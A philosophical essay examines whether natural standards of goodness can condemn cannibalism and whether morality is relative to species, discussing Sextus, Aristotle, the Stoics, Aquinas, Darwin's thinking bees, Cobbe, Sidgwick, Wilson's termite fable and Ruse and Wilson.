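Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic of the second or third century AD, collected many such stories and drew a stronger conclusion from them. In the passages Harland (2022) presents in *Mediterranean peoples*, Sextus reports that some peoples throw their dead to the fish and others leave them for dogs or vultures. Some kill and eat anyone over sixty but bury those who die young. He argues that whatever exists by nature affects everyone alike, so if rules about forbidden foods existed by nature, everyone would observe the same ones, and they don't. He suspends judgement about what is good or bad by nature and goes on following the ordinary rules of life, rather than concluding that everything is permissible. Harland warns that these stories may have little to do with how distant peoples really lived.

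Even if every story were true, an Aristotelian would reject the premise, because a standard can belong to a kind even if many members fall short of it. For example, having four legs would still be the standard for bobcats even if many had fewer.

Sextus has a better argument against philosophers who look to nature for the virtues, some of whom held that courage is naturally worth choosing because lions and bulls are naturally bold. He replies that deer and hares are naturally timid, so cowardice must be naturally worth choosing too, and he adds that most people are cowards. Foot would readily drop the appeal to lions, since she holds that each kind has its own standard. She would still have to explain why the timidity of most humans is a shortcoming and not simply how humans live, and her answer is that humans need courage. A similar answer about cannibalism would have to identify something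 that humans need and cannibals lack.

### Aristotle's brutish states

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VII.5), Aristotle thinks that a whole people can enjoy the wrong things. Some things are pleasant by nature, either without qualification or to particular kinds of animals and people. Other things are not, but a person may come to enjoy them through injury, illness or habit, or because he had a bad nature from the start.

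Aristotle describes some states as brutish. A woman was said to rip open pregnant women and eat the infants. Tribes around the Black Sea that had "gone savage" supposedly enjoyed raw meat and human flesh, or lent one another their children for feasts. He attributes other cases to disease or madness, including a man who sacrificed and ate his mother and a slave who ate another slave's liver. Under habit he lists people who pull out their hair, bite their nails, or eat coal and earth.

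Aristotle treats ordinary vice as a fault within the normal range of human desires. A glutton wants what everyone wants but takes too much of it. Someone who longs to eat a child has a desire outside that range, and Aristotle places such conditions "beyond the limits of vice". Phalaris, a Sicilian tyrant notorious for his cruelty, may at times have resisted a desire to eat a child, but Aristotle would call that self-control only by analogy.

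So he can call a practice unnatural even though entire peoples are said to follow it, because "pleasant by nature" does not mean "pleasant to most people in a given place". A taste that comes from damage or bad habits is unnatural even if every member of a tribe acquired it that way. Sextus's argument from disagreement therefore does not refute this view.

But Aristotle's explanation requires that some damage occurred, and his only evidence of damage in the Black Sea tribes is their taste for human flesh. The man who ate his mother was presumably mad in other ways that people could observe, but Aristotle has only hearsay about the tribes. In the same chapter he describes some races of "distant barbarians" as brutish by nature because they live by their senses alone, so he was evidently quick to believe that foreigners were defective.

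The Callatiae also fit the chapter poorly, since it concerns what people take pleasure in. They eat their fathers only after death, and nothing in Herodotus suggests that they do so because they enjoy the taste.

### The Stoics lift the ban

The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, believed in natural standards at least as firmly as Aristotle did. In *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition), the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius reports their view that justice, law and right reason exist by nature and not by convention. Against the kind of objection Sextus makes, some of them argued that if disagreement were a reason to give up philosophy, we would have to give up life altogether. Yet they also held that the wise man, who in their view never makes a mistake, "will even turn cannibal under stress of circumstances".

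Diogenes doesn't describe the circumstances, though a siege is an obvious possibility. Chrysippus, the third head of the school, supposedly reasoned that the body matters as little to us as our nails or hair. Sextus reports that Zeno defended incest similarly, by comparing it to rubbing any other part of a mother's body with one's hand. In each case the Stoic finds no rational objection to the act, only a custom against it, and concludes that a wise person may set the custom aside. The Stoics thus appealed to nature to permit a practice that nearly all Greeks condemned, whereas Aristotle had used nature to condemn a practice even though whole peoples accepted it.

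It seems fairly certain that the Stoics permitted eating human flesh in emergencies. Whether they permitted it generally is more doubtful, because some of the reports come from people who wanted to embarrass them. The remark about the wise man covers only emergencies and occurs in a fairly neutral summary of Stoic doctrine. Elsewhere Diogenes Laertius reports, without any such limit, that Chrysippus permitted eating the dead in the third book of *On Justice*, "at about line 1000". The line number suggests that somebody had looked the passage up, but Diogenes includes the report in a list of complaints by people who "run Chrysippus down", and they had no reason to mention any conditions he attached. Sextus goes further and says that the Stoics saw nothing wrong in eating other people's flesh or one's own, but he was collecting shocking disagreements and had no reason to soften this one.

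Aristotle and the Stoics may disagree less than they appear to. Aristotle describes people who *delight* in human flesh, whereas a Stoic in a besieged city would eat it because he had to, and need not enjoy it. The Callatiae are a harder case because they routinely ate their dead fathers. The reasoning attributed to Chrysippus implies that they did nothing wrong, but also that their horror of burning the dead was as foolish as the Greeks' horror of eating them. A philosopher who says this dismisses something both peoples cared about deeply.

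### Aquinas and the hot water

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas took up Aristotle's chapter in *Whether any pleasure is not natural?*, an article of the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II 31.7). He begins with an argument that no pleasure can be unnatural. According to this argument, pleasure is a kind of rest, and things come to rest only where they naturally belong, so whatever a person enjoys must suit his nature.

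Aquinas replies that what suits an individual may not suit the species. Human nature can mean reason, which distinguishes humans from other animals, and in that sense it is natural to enjoy contemplating the truth and acting virtuously. It can also mean what humans share with other animals, in which case the natural pleasures include food, drink, sleep and sex. In either sense, a natural principle of the species may become corrupted in a particular person. What is contrary to the nature of the species then becomes "connatural" to him, or natural to him in his present state. Aquinas compares this to water, which is not hot by nature, although once some water is hot, it is natural for that particular water to give heat.

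Aquinas says the corruption may come from the body, as when a fever makes sweet things taste bitter or a bad temperament makes some people enjoy eating earth and coal. It may also come from the soul, as when custom leads people to take pleasure in cannibalism or in sex with animals.

This improves on Aristotle in one respect, because Aquinas can admit that a cannibal sincerely enjoys his meal, without inner struggle, and still deny that his enjoyment is evidence of what suits human beings. Foot relies on a similar thought when she denies that the Wests' pleasure in murder was part of their good. But the distinction is useful only to someone who can already tell which pleasures are corrupt.

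### Telling a defect from a custom

We can tell that heat is not natural to water because hot water cools when left alone. Similarly, sweet things taste sweet again to a man who has recovered from a fever. Aquinas gives no comparable test for cannibalism. Callatiae raised in Greece would probably have wanted to burn their dead fathers, and Greeks raised among the Callatiae would probably have wanted to eat theirs. Custom explains both preferences, so tracing one to custom does not show that it is corrupt. Nor can an Aristotelian treat custom as a corrupting influence in general, because people also acquire the virtues through habit and upbringing.

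Aristotle and Aquinas disagree about what causes these tastes. Aristotle attributes eating coal to habit and the tribes' cannibalism to brutishness, while Aquinas attributes the taste for coal to bodily temperament and cannibalism to custom. Both are confident that the tastes are defective but much less clear about what produced them, so they seem to have reached the verdict before the explanation. A philosopher among the Callatiae could have made the same argument against cremation.

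With Foot's method, we can escape this circle by asking what part a practice plays in human life before deciding whether it is abhorrent. One thing to check is whether the practice causes disease. The Fore people of Papua New Guinea used to eat the brains of their dead at funerals, and many of them died of kuru, a fatal brain disease that takes years to develop. Marion (2025), in *An Alternative to Moral Vegetarianism for Meat-Eaters*, notes that banning the practice contained the epidemic. Researchers have also found a gene variant that protects against such diseases, and Marion expects that evolution or medicine could remove the danger. So kuru is a good reason not to eat brains, but it is the same kind of reason as the one against eating undercooked pork, and a cure would remove it.

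The method gives a firmer answer when cannibals kill. Human children depend on adults for years, so people who lent out their children for feasts would fail to do something that human life plainly requires. But this objection is to the killing, and it would be just as strong if nobody ate the children. In 1884 an English court tried two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy. Shahiefisally (2025) points out in *Fit for Consumption* that the judges ruled that necessity does not excuse murder and never addressed whether the eating was wrong.

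### Is anything wrong with eating the dead?

Marion argues that "the moral wrongness of cannibalism lacks a satisfactory ground". The argument is addressed to people who eat other meat, since vegetarians already have a reason to object. Marion considers several possible grounds and rejects them all:

- Cannibalism involves murder or injury. It need not, because people can eat those who have already died.
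- A society that allowed it would be unhappier. This may be true only for as long as the taboo lasts.
- A corpse has the dignity of a person. But only a living being can have that dignity, and a corpse merely used to be one.
- Respect for a person extends to the body after death. If it lasted for ever, we should have to be careful with any atoms that once belonged to somebody. Besides, some peoples eat their dead precisely in order to honour them.
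- It is disgusting. So are many things that people may permissibly do in private.

Marion adds that surgeons already use parts of the dead to keep other people alive, and asks why food should be different.

Lu (2013), in *Explaining the Wrongness of Cannibalism*, draws on the Aristotelian idea of a living thing as matter organised by a form to explain why cannibalism is wrong. On Marion's account, donated blood remains blood in the patient's veins and a transplanted organ remains that organ, but digestion breaks flesh down and uses it as mere material, regardless of what it was. On this account, eating a body is therefore always worse than transplanting from it. Shahiefisally describes Lu's underlying claim as one about duties to respect the dead, and repeats the philosopher J. Jeremy Wisnewski's objection that it would unfairly condemn, by European standards, peoples whose funerals include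 cannibalism.

Lu has found a real difference between eating a corpse and transplanting its organs. But cremation also destroys the form of a body, and so does burial, more slowly. If destroying the form shows disrespect, the Greeks treated their fathers no better than the Callatiae did. Lu could reply that eating a body puts it to use and burning it does not. This seems a better objection to someone who eats corpses because they are cheap than to a son who believes that eating his father's body is the last thing he can do for him. Marion also reports that Lu concedes the moral value of a corpse is too slight to rule out eating it when there is a sufficient moral justification, which brings Lu quite close to the Stoics on emergencies.

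An Aristotelian might do better to defend honouring the dead in general than to defend a ban on one way of honouring them. Shahiefisally imagines two societies that would test this defence. The people of Dunwich hold daily ceremonies for their dead and execute anyone who desecrates a corpse, while the people of Redhook think corpses deserve no respect and defile them. Shahiefisally uses the example against the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, who once argued that the dead keep their rights through their continuing presence in the lives of the living. On that view the dead would have rights in Dunwich and none in Redhook. An Aristotelian would ask instead whether people in Redhook live worse for having no way to honour their dead, for instance because they cope badly with grief. Observation could help to answer that without anyone first having to find Redhook repugnant. But an Aristotelian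 who argued this way could no longer condemn the Callatiae, and Aquinas would have to narrow his example to cannibals who kill, or who eat the dead with contempt.

Real examples of Redhook may be hard to find. Sextus's closest example is some cave-dwellers who tied a corpse's head to its feet and threw stones at it, laughing. But this seems to have been something like a funeral, since they first carried the corpse up a hill and afterward left it under a heap of stones.

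## Darwin's hive-bees with a conscience

The cannibals of the ancient debate were human, so an Aristotelian could reply that they lived badly by a standard they shared with everyone else. Charles Darwin made that reply harder by turning to another social animal, the honeybee. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he tries to explain how conscience could have arisen naturally, and he sees that, if he is right, other species might have a very different conscience from ours.

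### How a social animal gets a conscience

Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and offspring, would "inevitably" acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as well developed as a human's. The animal starts out enjoying the company of its fellows, feeling some sympathy with them and helping them in various ways. These feelings extend only to its own group, not to its whole species.

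As its intellect grows, a social animal cannot help remembering what it has done. Hunger is strong while it lasts, but it soon passes and is hard to recall vividly, whereas the social instinct is always present. So an ape that snatched food from a companion will later compare a faint memory of hunger with a sympathy it still feels, and be dissatisfied with what it did. Once the animals have language, they can tell one another how each ought to act for the public good, and this common opinion becomes their main guide. They care about it because they sympathise with those who hold it. Habit then strengthens both the social instinct and their obedience to the common opinion.

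This account does not settle what the social instincts must favour. Darwin says that animals might have a sense of beauty and yet admire very different things, and he thinks the same could be true of right and wrong. As an extreme case, he supposes that humans "were reared under precisely the same conditions as hive-bees". Unmarried females would then "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees do, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. He says the bee itself would gain "some feeling of right or wrong, or a conscience", and an "inward monitor" would tell it that it should have followed the more enduring of two impulses.

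Darwin has shifted here from humans living in a hive to bees that think like humans. Humans merely *reared* in a hive would still be human, and Aquinas could say that custom had corrupted them, as he said of cannibals. The example threatens an Aristotelian only if life in the hive has shaped the creatures' nature, or if they are bees to begin with. Hallvard Lillehammer, in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, notes that Darwin does not distinguish between circumstances outside the individual and those within. In the dispute that followed, both Darwin and his critics discussed thinking bees.

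### The arithmetic of the hive

Real worker bees feed the males, called drones, through the summer. In autumn, when there are no more young queens to mate with and the hive needs its honey for the winter, the workers drive the drones out to die. Queens also kill rival queens. The killer is more often a sister than the mother, who has usually left with a swarm before her daughters emerge. Workers sometimes interfere by guarding the cells of queens that have not yet emerged.

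Darwin, who knew nothing of genes, explained such instincts by the good of the community. Since the 1960s biologists, following W. D. Hamilton, have also asked how likely a worker is to share a given gene with the relatives she helps or harms. That likelihood depends on how bees determine sex. A fertilised egg becomes a female, with one set of chromosomes from each parent. An unfertilised egg becomes a male, with a single set from his mother and no father.

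A gene picked at random from a worker has a one-half chance of having come from her father. If the queen mated only once, the worker's sister has the same father, and he had only one set of genes to give, so the sister certainly has that gene too. If the gene came from their mother, who had two sets, the sister has it with a probability of one half. The chance that a sister shares the gene is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. A brother inherits nothing from the worker's father, so his chance is ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼.

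Workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into sons. A worker's son carries half of her genes. Full sisters share ¾ of their genes, so a full sister's son carries half of that, or ⅜. A worker passes on more of her genes through her own sons than through her sisters' sons. She passes on fewer still through her brothers, the queen's sons, so she has no genetic reason to prefer them to her sisters' sons.

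But a honeybee queen usually mates with ten or more drones, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters. If *n* drones father equal numbers of workers, any two workers have the same father with probability 1/*n*. A worker's average relatedness to a sister then falls to ¼ + 1/(2*n*), and her relatedness to a sister's son is half of that. Her relatedness to a brother stays at ¼, because drones have no father.

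| Relative of a worker | Queen mated once | Queen mated with ten drones |
|---|---|---|
| Own son | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sister (average) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Sister's son (average) | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| Brother | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When a queen mates with more than two males, a worker shares fewer genes, on average, with other workers' sons than with the queen's sons, who are her brothers. Other things being equal, selection then favours workers who destroy one another's eggs and leave room for the queen's sons. Honeybee workers do eat one another's eggs, and biologists call this worker policing.

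These figures do not make killing brothers advantageous in general, because a hive needs drones to pass on its genes. But a drone in autumn has almost no chance of fathering offspring, so a worker loses very little by his death.

If thinking bees approved of whatever their instincts favoured, they might consider it a duty to eat a sister's eggs when the queen had ten mates but not when she had one. The arithmetic also complicates Darwin's view that these instincts exist for the good of the community. Policing may well help the hive, since workers that lay eggs do less work, but selection would favour it even if the hive gained nothing.

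### The objection in steps

With the bees as its example, the social-nature objection runs as follows:

1. The social nature of a species settles what is right for its members.
2. There could be a species as intelligent as ours whose social nature called for killing brothers and fertile daughters.
3. So it would be right for members of that species to kill their brothers and fertile daughters.
4. But this would not be right for any creature that understood what it was doing.
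5. So the social nature of a species does not settle what is right for its members.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep step 1 must reject step 2 or step 4. Thompson in effect rejects step 4 when he allows that Callicles might be right about Martians.

Step 1 is a claim about moral *truth*, and people often confuse it with two weaker claims. The first is that moral *feelings* depend on social nature, so that a thinking bee would feel guilty about sparing her brother. The second is that moral *judgements* depend on it, so that she would sincerely say it was wrong to spare him. These claims differ because someone can feel guilty about an act without judging it wrong. A man brought up to think it sinful to play cards on Sunday may still feel guilty about playing long after he has stopped believing it is wrong. And even if the bee felt guilty and judged that she had done wrong,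 she might be mistaken. We can explain why people once judged that the sun went round the earth without agreeing with them.

Most of Darwin's passage concerns feelings and judgements. His unmarried females would "think" killing a duty, and his bee would have a "feeling" of right or wrong. But he also writes that "the one would have been right and the other wrong", and promises to return to these terms. He may only be reporting what the bee's "inward monitor" would tell it. A debunking argument could start from a claim about what the bees would feel and judge, but the social-nature objection needs the claim that killing would actually be right for them. Darwin's best-known critic took him to be making that second claim.

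### Cobbe's compass without a pole

Frances Power Cobbe (1822–1904) was an Irish-born philosopher who campaigned for women's suffrage and against experiments on live animals. Darwin sent her an advance copy of his book. She attacked it in her April 1871 essay *Darwinism in Morals*, which Alison Stone reprints in *Frances Power Cobbe*, a collection of her writings. Cobbe objected to Darwin's account of conscience. She did not object to the evolution of the human body, which she thought a more religious idea than creation in six days.

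Cobbe believed that one moral law holds for every free being and that we know its principles by intuition, as we know the axioms of geometry. But she thought the acts it requires depend on circumstances. We know from geometry that a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but we have to measure a field to find out whether it is such a triangle. Similarly, we know by intuition that we should love our neighbour, but we learn from experience what our neighbour needs. In a world where nobody needed food there would be no duty to feed the hungry, and among immortals there could be no murder. So Cobbe could accept that thinking bees would have some unfamiliar duties, but not that benevolence might ever require a worker to kill the drones, as real workers do.

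Cobbe thought that if Darwin was right, conscience was like a compass needle with no pole to point to. Our idea of justice would be a "provincial prejudice" that better-informed people on Mars might smile at, and God might have a code that included every cruelty. She wrote that the triumph of such doctrines would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". She argued that people had resisted temptation because they believed that yielding was against the law of the universe, and that a rule that had merely proved convenient would not restrain them as strongly.

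This is a prediction about what would happen if people believed Darwin, and it has no bearing on whether he was right. Cobbe herself said that if science showed good cause for his doctrines, people would have to face the consequences.

Cobbe has a better argument, about remorse. She imagines an accident at sea in which someone tries to save a friend and unintentionally causes his death. This person would feel deep regret, whereas someone who withheld help out of jealousy would feel remorse, perhaps for life. Darwin's account explains why we wish we had acted differently once a passing impulse has faded, but Cobbe points out that it explains equally well why we wish we had gone to bed instead of staying up to talk. A bee that spared her brother might therefore feel a nagging dissatisfaction without any thought of a sacred duty. Darwin could reply that condemnation from the other workers supplies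 what is missing. That helps, but minding what they think is still different from thinking that they are right.

Cobbe also argued from history. Some peoples had killed infants and old people for thousands of years because it was useful, she wrote, but no one had ever seen this sense of usefulness turn into a sense of duty. Her evidence was thin, and she could not know how all these people regarded what they did. Herodotus's Callatiae apparently did feel bound to eat their dead fathers, although they did not kill them.

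### A superior bee

Darwin first answered Cobbe privately, in a letter his wife wrote on 14 April 1871 (*From Emma Darwin to F. P. Cobbe*). He held that even among thinking bees, the principle of acting for the good of others in the community and the species would "still hold sovereign sway". He wrote much the same that day to the journalist John Morley, who had reviewed the book (*To John Morley*).

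Like Cobbe's own position, this answer has one principle with different applications. It also makes morality less relative to species than the passage about the bees suggests, since bees and humans would be following the same principle. But Cobbe did not accept that principle, because she thought that what is useful to a community may still be wrong. Stone explains in *Frances Power Cobbe* that the bees only confirmed this for Cobbe, since if they could commit murder for the general welfare, then serving it was not always right.

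In 1872 Cobbe republished the essay in a book, which the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick reviewed in the *Academy* on 15 June. Sidgwick, a utilitarian, judged actions by how much they add to the happiness of all. According to Stone, Sidgwick took Darwin to be making the harmless point that different acts promote the general happiness in different circumstances. He also doubted that intelligent bees would keep their old habits, and felt sure that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution of the population question".

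Workers who disliked killing their brothers could find a milder solution. Worker bees build larger cells for drones than for workers, and the queen lays unfertilised eggs in the larger ones. If the workers built fewer of these cells, they would have fewer drones to drive out in autumn. The hive's drones might then father fewer of the next generation's queens, but intelligent bees could decide whether to accept that.

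Sidgwick's confidence depends on what a superior bee would care about. According to Lillehammer, Sidgwick later held that ethics rests on a few self-evident principles, one of which is that no individual's good matters more than another's from the point of view of the universe. A bee who understood this would have to count the drone's death as a loss. Bees who could not understand it would be ignorant of a moral truth, as they might be of a mathematical one. On this view Sidgwick would reject step 1 of the objection, and so would Cobbe. Both compared ethics to geometry, though they disagreed about whether the general happiness is what makes acts right.

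Arabella Buckley, a science writer who moved in the same circles as Darwin and Cobbe, gave a reason to doubt that intelligence would make bees kinder. In *Life and Her Children* (1881) she wrote that ants care for their nestmates "more as parts of the community than as individuals". Stone applies this to bees and finds it a better answer to Cobbe than Darwin's. In vertebrates, concern for the group grows out of affection between parents and children, so a human conscience would resist sacrificing a brother to the group. This is reassuring about humans, but it strengthens the social-nature objection, because a thinking bee with no sympathy for individuals would have no obvious reason to want a milder solution.

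Darwin replied to both critics in a note to the second edition of the *Descent* (1874). In answer to Sidgwick, he wrote that humans, judging by the habits of "many or most savages", solve the problem by killing infant girls, by giving one woman several husbands and by promiscuity, so one could doubt whether the solution would be milder. Against Cobbe, he repeated that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community. He answered her warning about the knell of virtue by hoping that few people held their belief in the permanence of virtue "on so weak a tenure".

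The remark about "savages" is far too sweeping, but some human societies certainly have practised infanticide, so intelligence does not guarantee mildness. Sidgwick, however, was talking about a *superior* bee, and people who killed infants may have been wrong even by standards they could have come to accept. Lillehammer sees a worse difficulty for Darwin. If the good of the community justifies what the bees do, it would also justify killing infant girls wherever that practice arose for the community's good. Darwin probably did not want to approve of that, but he gives no reason for treating the two cases differently.

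### Arnhart and the bee police

Cobbe's worry has modern supporters. In a reply to them quoted in Secular Frontier's *Do the Bee Police Enforce God's Law?*, the American political theorist Larry Arnhart accepts much of what she feared. He says they expect a "moral cosmology", in which God, reason or nature has woven morality into the universe. He rejects this and holds that morality rests on our evolved human nature, so what is moral for us need not be moral for another species with a moral sense. He sees nothing nihilistic in admiring "the bee police" for their evolved system of law enforcement.

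A standard can be relative to a species and still be real. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that are harmless to people, but the danger to dogs is still real. Facts about how humans ought to live could likewise be as real as facts about what humans can safely eat. So Cobbe was too quick to infer that if right and wrong differ between intelligent species, they do not really exist.

It is harder to show that such a morality is binding. Foot met this problem with the cheat who admits he is a defective human and asks why he should mind. If humans evolved to punish cheats, that explains why cheating often goes badly, but it gives a cheat whom nobody will catch no reason to stop. Evolution also gave humans cruel and selfish inclinations, as Cobbe insisted, so Arnhart needs a way to decide which parts of our nature have authority. Foot, who counted a honeybee that does not dance as defective,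 would look to what the species needs. Without a standard like that, infanticide could be called "grounded in our evolved human nature" as easily as justice.

The bee police are a poor test of Arnhart's view, because real bees do not understand what they are doing. Cobbe herself thought that an animal without a moral sense destroys as guiltlessly as a flood or a storm. It is harder to say whether we could admire bees that did understand. Efficient enforcement would not be enough, since we would not admire a human police force for efficiently killing infants whose parents had no permit.

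Arnhart also writes as if a species had a single point of view, but workers and drones have sharply different interests. A thinking worker might consider the autumn killing a sacred duty, while a thinking drone could ask why he should die because the workers need honey. Aristotle held that speech allows humans to argue about what is just, and bees that acquired speech could do so too. If the drone had the better argument, the killing would be wrong by a standard that bees themselves could recognise, with no appeal to a moral cosmology or to human disgust. The reply that drones with a bee's social nature would go willingly adds an assumption to Darwin's example that makes it less disturbing.

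Lillehammer suggests asking what would happen if the bees stopped killing. If they could move to another stable way of life, humans would have good reason to question the bees' belief that killing is right, because the killing would cause a great deal of needless suffering. If stopping would threaten their survival, he thinks we might do better to withhold judgement. In step 2, "called for" could mean that the species could not live without killing, or only that its members have strong instincts to kill. An Aristotelian who follows Anscombe and Foot has to accept step 3 only if the killing is necessary for the bees' good, and in that case step 4 is much less obvious.

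## Wilson's termites, and a species for which cannibalism is right

Darwin supposed that a thinking bee would have a conscience, but he said little about its other beliefs. A century later, the American biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote a creed for a termite. Wilson was an expert on ants and the best-known advocate of sociobiology, which explains the social behaviour of animals, including humans, by natural selection. His University of Michigan lecture, *Comparative Social Theory* (Wilson, 1979), begins with a speech in which a termite scholar presents this creed.

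The scholar's ancestors grew to ten kilograms, evolved larger brains and learned to write in scents. Termite universities teach the natural sciences, the social sciences and the "termitities". The scholar reports that termite philosophers have found moral imperatives that are "mostly self-evident and universal". They include the love of darkness, the sanctity of the caste system, the evil of reproduction by workers and the rejection of individual rights. Termites also take joy in cannibalism and in giving up their bodies as food when sick or injured, since "it is more blessed to be eaten than to eat".

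Real termites do much of this. Workers usually leave reproduction to a king and queen. Termites recover nitrogen, which is scarce in wood, by eating dead and injured nestmates. In many species, a termite that sheds its skin loses the microbes that digest its food. It replaces them by feeding from a nestmate's anus, which the scholar also counts as a pleasure. Each practice helps termites to live as they do. A termite that hid its injuries to avoid being eaten might therefore be defective in the same way as Foot's wolf that eats from the kill but does not hunt.

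Some of Wilson's termite biologists argue that termite ethics reflects the peculiar course of termite evolution, and scholars in the "termitities" reply by citing the naturalistic fallacy, Moore's name for the mistake of identifying goodness with a natural property. Wilson is mocking human philosophers who consider their own principles self-evident, since a termite could be just as sure of the opposite. This is awkward for Cobbe, who appeals to intuition, but less so for Foot, who never claimed that human virtues would seem obvious to every intelligent creature.

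Wilson concludes that humans have their own nature and morality, which are a tiny part of the range of possible ones. He calls our moral precepts "species-specific" but also "our ultimate guides". He thinks some inherited impulses, such as hostility to strangers and unrestrained reproduction, may have served hunter-gatherers well but have become dangerous. He recognizes that this leaves people in the odd position of choosing among their inherited impulses by standards that are themselves inherited impulses. He warns that a society that departs from its innate precepts for long will end up dissatisfied and unstable, with fewer descendants, but the same reasoning would support termites continuing to eat their injured.

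### One route to civilisation, or many

Later in the lecture Wilson considers the possibility that evolution can produce a civilisation by only one route, which would rule out the termite civilisation in his fable. A species might need to communicate mainly by sight and sound, be large enough to carry a brain of at least ten billion neurons, and live in groups organised like those of mammals rather than insects. In that case "all civilizations might be at least roughly hominoid", and by studying them we could find ethical premises that hold for all of them. Wilson very much doubts that there is only one route, but he thinks the idea is worth exploring.

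There is some support for it. Insects carry oxygen to their tissues through air tubes instead of in blood, which is probably one reason the heaviest living insects weigh only about a hundred grams. A civilisation also depends on the young learning from the old, so its members probably need long childhoods and teachers they can trust. Hursthouse's argument for honesty would then apply to any civilised species, whatever its ancestors were.

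But a shared evolutionary route would not by itself make the shared premises true. If every civilised species had to pass through a stage of tribal warfare, they might all despise outsiders and all be wrong to do so. The single route also would not rule out everything in the termite's creed, because humans are hominoid and some human peoples have eaten their dead.

An Aristotelian would in any case be unwise to rely much on the biological impossibility of such termites. Foot and Thompson offer an account of what goodness in a living thing consists in, so it should give an acceptable answer about any life form we can coherently describe. If the termite example fails only because insects can't grow that large, the theory avoids an unacceptable consequence only by luck.

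### Inherited rules of mental development

Wilson later worked with the philosopher of biology Michael Ruse to turn the fable into an argument. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and Wilson (1986) start from epigenetic rules, which are inherited processes of mental development that make people likely to think or act in one of a few ways out of the many they can imagine. The rules make some beliefs much easier to acquire than others, but don't determine particular beliefs.

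Their clearest example is colour. The wavelength of light varies continuously, but people see four basic colours with narrow, ambiguous zones between them. Researchers asked native speakers of twenty languages to place their colour words on a chart, and the words fell into four clusters that matched those colours. A second experiment involved the Dani of New Guinea, whose language had very few colour words. Volunteers who were taught invented words centred on the four clusters learned about twice as quickly as those whose words were placed off-centre.

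Ruse and Wilson's main example for morality is incest between brothers and sisters. Children who live closely together before the age of about six rarely feel strong sexual attraction to each other later, even if they are unrelated, as in Israeli kibbutzim or Chinese households that raised a girl alongside her future husband. Ruse and Wilson explain that inbreeding produces more children with serious genetic disorders, so selection favoured people who developed this inhibition. Societies then strengthened it with taboos.

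This is fairly good evidence of an inherited aversion. It is weaker evidence about moral conviction, because someone can have no desire to sleep with a sibling without thinking it wrong for others to do so. Ruse and Wilson admit that morality covers much more than incest, and they expect later research to find similar rules behind ideas such as fairness. If they are right, inherited rules strongly influence what humans find right and wrong.

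Their next premise is that such rules differ between species because each species has its own evolutionary history. They say it is "easy to conceive" of intelligent aliens whose moral code includes cannibalism, incest, parricide, the love of darkness and decay, and eating one another's faeces. They add that many animals do some of these things, and that we might too if our ancestors had not been savanna apes.

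It is also easy to conceive of a flying elephant. Some animals fly and some weigh five tonnes, but it doesn't follow that one animal could do both. Likewise, the fact that some animals kill their parents and others build civilisations doesn't prove that any species could combine the two. The items on the list differ a good deal in this respect:

- **Eating the dead** is plainly compatible with intelligence, because humans have done it.
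- **Parricide** is harder to combine with culture, since a species that killed its parents early would lose its teachers. It might manage if the killing came after the lessons.
- **Incest** depends on how much harm inbreeding does. In some termites, siblings mate with each other after the founding king or queen dies, and the colony carries on.

In the 1979 lecture Wilson had called incest evil "by almost any conceivable standard", because of the damage to offspring. Seven years later he and Ruse listed it among the things that another species might consider moral. The two statements are compatible if inbreeding does the aliens no harm. But then humans and aliens could both accept that one shouldn't cause serious disorders in one's children, and would differ only in what causes them. They would be applying the same principle differently, as Darwin had said of the bees, and the alien code would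 be much more like ours.

Cannibalism of the injured is a better example for Ruse and Wilson, because the termite scholar values being eaten and doesn't merely tolerate cannibalism for the sake of the colony. The scholar also has no concept of an individual whose interests might count against the practice.

### From another belief to another truth

Ruse and Wilson conclude that "no abstract moral principles exist outside the particular nature of individual species". But their argument so far shows at most what different species would *believe*. As with Darwin's bees, a conclusion about what is *true* requires a further step.

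The gap is easy to miss because Ruse and Wilson use "premises" sometimes for inherited dispositions to judge, which certainly could differ between species, and sometimes for the principles that would make those judgements correct. They need a reason to conclude that no principle holds for every species, and the one they give might be called the redundancy argument.

According to this argument, natural selection fully explains why humans think about right and wrong as they do, without reference to moral truths outside us. We would hold the same moral beliefs even if there were no such truths. That would make an objective morality redundant, which Ruse and Wilson say is the last thing it could be. They add that we have no reason to presume evolution has brought our beliefs into line with external truths, so if such truths exist, "perhaps cannibalism is obligatory".

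The remark about cannibalism is the best part of the argument. If nothing connects our moral beliefs with the moral truth, the truth could be anything, even something that horrifies us, and the termite scholar's species might be the only one with true moral beliefs. This is a reason to doubt our moral beliefs, but Ruse and Wilson want to conclude that external moral truths do not exist. Someone who guesses how many coins are in a jar would have made the same guess if the jar had held a different number. The guess is therefore no evidence of how many coins there are, but the jar still holds a definite number of them.

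Ruse (2020) later suggested a premise that would help to close this gap. In *Building blocks of morality*, he asks how we could be sure that true morality does not demand that sisters kill their brothers. If we could go through life entirely deceived about it, he writes, "that doesn't sound like morality at all". He thinks a real morality must be accessible to everyone. This is somewhat plausible, since it is odd to suppose that people have a duty no human could ever discover. But whole societies have been wrong about slavery, so accessible can't mean obvious. And even if humans could never discover a duty to eat one another, this would show only that humans have no such duty.

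The argument is also aimed at moral truths outside human nature, which Aristotelian naturalists do not believe in. For Foot, promise-breaking is wrong because of how humans depend on one another. That dependence is part of a sensible account of how our moral feelings evolved, because people who could not rely on one another would have done badly. So the facts Foot appeals to are not redundant in the way that moral truths outside human nature would be. However, selection favours leaving descendants rather than living well, and Foot would still have to say when what serves one does not serve the other.

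### Objective for humans, or an illusion for everyone

Ruse and Wilson try to reassure readers who fear that anything will now be permissible. They write that the rules of mental development are "relative only to the species", not to the individual, so nobody is free to invent a private morality. Yet they say that our genes make us believe, falsely, that a disinterested, objective morality binds us, and that this "illusion of objectivity" makes us cooperate.

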